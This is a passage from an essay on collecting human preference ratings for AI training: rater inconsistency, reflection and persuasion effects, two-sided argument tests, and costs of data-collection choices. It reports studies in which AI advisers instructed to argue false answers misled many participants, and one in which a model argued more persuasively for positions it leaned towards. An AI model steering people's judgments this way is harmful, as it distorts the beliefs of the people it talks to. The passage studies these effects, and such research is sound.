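A rater can also be inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers answer A to B because it is shorter, B to C because it is kinder, and C to A because it is more complete. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and no set of scores can match all three preferences. If many raters chose this way, the standard method would give all three answers the same score, just as it would if the raters were indifferent. But these raters do care which answer they get. They have not decided how to weigh brevity, kindness and completeness against one another.

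Finally, someone may accept a view that they would reject if they heard more of the arguments, as a voter might after reading only the story that favours curiosity over discipline. This problem gets worse if people construct their preferences from whatever is on their mind, because whoever chooses which considerations to present then partly determines the preference.

Even a wider hearing can't cover everything, and two equally thorough ones could leave the same person with different views. In that case there may be no single preference to record, and a developer would do better to record that the person is undecided. But some hearings are still better than others. Someone who has read both stories knows everything that a reader of only one knows, and more. If they change their mind after the second story, they have good reason to trust the later judgment over the earlier one.

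Experience can also give people more to consider. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people about an AI system's answer when they receive it and again once its consequences are visible. A person may prefer confident advice about a job offer when they receive it, then think less of it after a month in the job. They wanted good advice both times, but only the second judgment could take account of how the advice turned out.

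### Where the limits matter little

Some preferences need no defence. A person who has used AI systems for years may know that they like short replies without bullet points. They have tried the alternatives and no fact about the world would change their mind, so other people's arguments have little to correct, and discussion could only make them less frank. The sensible procedure is to ask them and apply the answer to their own conversations.

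Asking raters to reflect gains little for the time it takes when one answer is plainly better than the other. If one answer contains working code and the other's code does not run, a rater can test both, and anyone who chose wrongly will see it at once. The question is then close to an intellective task, and a single person who spots the fault can convince the rest. Raters who are paying attention will mostly agree without any reflection.

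Both categories have unclear boundaries. Someone may have a settled taste for replies that agree with everything they say, but that taste affects how well informed they are, and they might give it up if they saw how often the agreement was undeserved. A taste also stops being purely personal when a developer uses it to train one model for everyone. A difference in quality is plain only if raters can see it. If two answers about a medical treatment are both fluent and well organised but one rests on an outdated trial, a rater without medical training cannot recognise the better one and has to rely on whoever explains the difference.

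## How can one tell an improved judgment from one that was merely moved?

Suppose a rater picks answer A, talks with an interviewer, and then picks answer B. The interview may have improved the rater's judgment or merely moved it. Or the rater may never have had a preference, and might have picked B the next day without an interview. Developers have to rule out this last possibility first, because they can't tell what an interview changed until they know how often answers change without one.

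### Was there a preference to begin with?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which are answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion, to genuine preferences, which stay the same over time and across rewordings of the question. Constructed preferences lie in between, since they reflect things the person cares about but depend on which of these come to mind.

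In PRISM, a public collection of ratings of AI replies, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to imagine a preference that explains this. Another person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This looks more like a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

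Ghafouri and colleagues suggest four checks: repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, and ask different questions about the same value. These checks would miss some problems. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean comforting, when the others take it to mean informative, can be perfectly consistent while rating a different quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how much inconsistent raters affect the result in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to an AI system is. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by half that gap, or 6.6 points, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe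 the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering produces.

These results show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Raters counted as inconsistent if their ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, varied widely compared with random selections of their own ratings. A rater who carefully separates a worried parent's question from a dangerous one could therefore look less consistent than one who marks everything on the theme as harmful. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

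Studies that repeat the same question better show how often answers change by themselves. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. People changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same AI answers again after three days. Judgments that one answer was "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments.

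If 15% of answers to hard moral questions change after a reflection procedure, the procedure may therefore have had no effect. To find out, developers need a control group like those in deliberative polls.

Even a real change can be hard to interpret. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer patient characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

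The reasons people give for their judgments can mislead too. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) studies choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected, and may go on to justify that option as their own choice. The paper concludes that developers who collect ratings cannot tell such invented justifications from genuine ones. It also cites experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

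### Arguing both sides

To test whether a procedure only pushes people, a data collector can run it in both directions. A random half of the participants hears the case for A, and the other half hears the case for B. The collector then counts how many of those who initially disagreed with the case they heard came to agree with it.

In the table, half of the participants initially prefer A and half prefer B, and nobody abandons a view after hearing a case for it.

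| Opponents of A whom the case for A moves | Opponents of B whom the case for B moves | Support for A if everyone hears the case for A | Support for A if everyone hears the case for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 65% | 36% |
| 30% | 5% | 65% | 47.5% |

In the top row, the results mostly reflect persuasion. Recorded support for A could be 65% or 36%, depending on which case the organisers chose. Both cases may be good, but then the participants are divided or undecided, and neither figure shows that.

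In the bottom row, A may be better supported, easier to argue in a short conversation, or closer to what its opponents already believed. Recorded support still differs by 17.5 points depending on which case people hear, so finding that A has the stronger case would not justify presenting A alone.

The test also needs a group that hears neither case. If 5% of people switch without hearing either one, the case for B in the bottom row had no effect. The test needs many participants too. With 100 opponents on each side, the margin of error on the difference between 30% and 28% is about 13 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 630 on each side.

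*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a two-sided test on moral questions. In its experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences, and judged it again. Each group gave more weight to the kind of reasoning its version had used. Two weeks later both shifts remained, although the shift towards rules had shrunk.

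Neither group cared less about the other consideration than before, so each could say it had learned something. But their verdicts on the same dilemmas had moved apart, and where the groups now disagree, they cannot both have moved towards the better verdict. A developer who had used only one version would have recorded a lasting change and could easily have taken it for progress.

People may also move more towards one side because the arguer presents that side more coherently. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes spoken conversations in which an AI system argued that feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The system was more coherent when it argued "not far enough", and it moved people more. People also moved towards "not far enough" when the system had no instructions to persuade them. The paper suggests that a model's arguments for positions it already leans towards may be more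 coherent "regardless of merit".

The arguer's instructions also matter, as Costello and colleagues found when they told an AI system to use only accurate claims about conspiracy theories. Fact-checking can help make a test fair when the dispute is about facts. For questions of value, the collector could let people who hold each view write or approve the case for it, and use more than one model to present the cases.

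### Trying the procedure on questions with known answers

A collector can also run the same procedure on disputed factual questions with known answers, to see whether it moves more people towards true answers than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Each had two possible answers, and people got about half right on their own. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. The table gives the share who switched when the adviser disagreed with them.

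| Who heard what | Switched to a true answer | Switched to a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants, conversation with an AI system | 76% | 82% |
| Confident participants, conversation with an AI system | 81% | 48% |
| Confident participants, only the AI system's answer | 25% | 32% |
| Confident participants, conversation with a person | 65% | 33% |

The truth had a clear advantage in conversations with confident participants but none when people were unsure, presumably because they knew too little to spot a false argument. After the conversations in the top row, people were much more confident (76 out of 100 on average, up from 21), but the share who were right went from 51% to 47%.

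The third row shows another useful test, in which people see others' answers but not their reasons. True answers had no advantage there, so the advantage in the second row seems to have come from the conversation and not from the answers sounding right. In both rows, however, each adviser was either always right or always wrong on the four questions that count here. That could have affected the result, though nobody told participants which answers were correct.

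Reasons also made the AI system better at misleading people. On a later question, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident in. It persuaded 42% of people in conversation and 17% when they saw only its answer. If reasons move people more than a bare answer does, people are not just copying the answer, but the reasons may still be bad.

People also became more careful only when they learned the right answers. In an experiment where nobody told them the answers, an adviser that had been wrong all four times persuaded 89% of participants on the next question, and one that had been right every time persuaded 90%. Participants who learned the right answer after each question trusted the unreliable adviser less. People never get that kind of correction on value questions, so they may not notice if an interviewer repeatedly leads them astray.

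A procedure that fails on factual questions should not be trusted on value questions, but success on factual questions only suggests that it will work on value questions too. A confident participant can often compare a false factual claim with something they know, while someone who hears that discipline matters less than curiosity has no similar fact to check that claim against.

### Asking again, and asking other groups

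Asking the question again weeks later shows whether a change lasted. Much of the shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded after a month, so a collector who asked only once would have overstated the effect. But a change that fades may still have been an improvement, because people also forget good reasons, and the two groups in the moral dilemma experiment show that a lasting change need not be one.

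A stricter test is whether a judgment stays the same when the question is reworded. One rater in the PluriHarms data gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for the same dangerous information about a nuclear reactor. If wording alone can reverse a judgment like this, it is too early to ask whether reflection improved it. But passing the test does not show that a judgment has improved, because someone with a firm prejudice will also give the same answer in any wording.

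Data collectors could also ask people whether they approve of how their judgment changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring whether people still support the course of an interaction when they look back on it at the end. But they look back with the preferences they have by then, which the interaction may have shaped. For example, someone who came to value curiosity over discipline because of a one-sided story will probably approve of that change.

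Having separate groups with different mixes of people discuss the same question helps show whether a majority or a confident speaker swayed any one group. If the groups start with different opinions and end close together, something other than those opinions probably brought them there. In the Colorado experiment, the liberal and conservative groups ended further apart than they started, which suggests that the result depended largely on who was in each group.

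Convergence is still only suggestive, because all the groups may have read the same slanted briefing or shared the same prejudice. Comparing different procedures makes a shared briefing less of a worry. For the benchmark *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 Americans had conversations with one of six language models, most about policy and the rest about travel. Across 65 proposals, average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls after the policy conversations, but not after the travel conversations. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx designed the benchmark to judge how people change their minds without requiring agreement about which way they should move.

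The match was incomplete. Deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a 0–10 scale, but conversations with AI systems did not bring them closer. The six models also moved people in very similar ways, so agreement between models adds little independent evidence. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls and point out that very different processes can produce the same change of opinion.

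### Choices when collecting the data

The tests need records that ordinary preference collection does not keep. Each of the following choices makes some of them possible, at a cost.

| Choice | What it makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before and after reflection | Seeing who changed and in which direction | More time, and people may stick to their first answer |
| Have some people answer twice without reflecting | Separating the effect of reflection from ordinary changes | Payment for ratings that add little to the training data |
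| Repeat and reword some items | Finding non-attitudes and answers that depend on wording | At least 5% more ratings, and skilled work to write fair rewordings |
| Choose at random which side to argue | Measuring how far the arguer steers people | More participants, some of whom hear a misleading case and need a correction afterwards |
| Collect final answers privately | Keeping members' own views separate from the group's verdict | No agreed answer to use as a label |
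| Keep disagreement and indecision on record | Preserving minority views | A harder training problem, because a standard reward model gives each answer one score |

Some of these costs are small. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. They estimate that adding rewordings raises the extra cost to 15–25%, and that a full study with long delays and interviews adds at least 50%. The lighter checks are affordable for most projects, and the full study makes sense for a dataset that many developers will use.

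Asking people for a first judgment can affect the second, because someone who has just committed to an answer may not want to contradict it. Ye and colleagues had students rank answers first, so they could see what changed but not whether the early ranking had made students reluctant to change more. Asking a random half of the participants only at the end would show this, but it would leave no record of their initial judgments.

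Private final answers are worth collecting even though they don't produce an agreed label. Counting the votes of people who judged a debate separately worked better than having judges discuss it, and a collector can combine private answers the same way. But a vote count leaves out the reasons raised in discussion, so the collector has to record those too.

A record of disagreement should also include people who could not decide. Suppose 100 people compare two answers after hearing both sides, and 55 prefer A, 25 prefer B and 20 are undecided. A standard reward model will learn that 69% of people prefer A if the developer drops the undecided people, and only that A won if the developer keeps just the majority's choice. The full record shows that 45 people did not choose A, but the developer still has to decide how an AI system should answer them.
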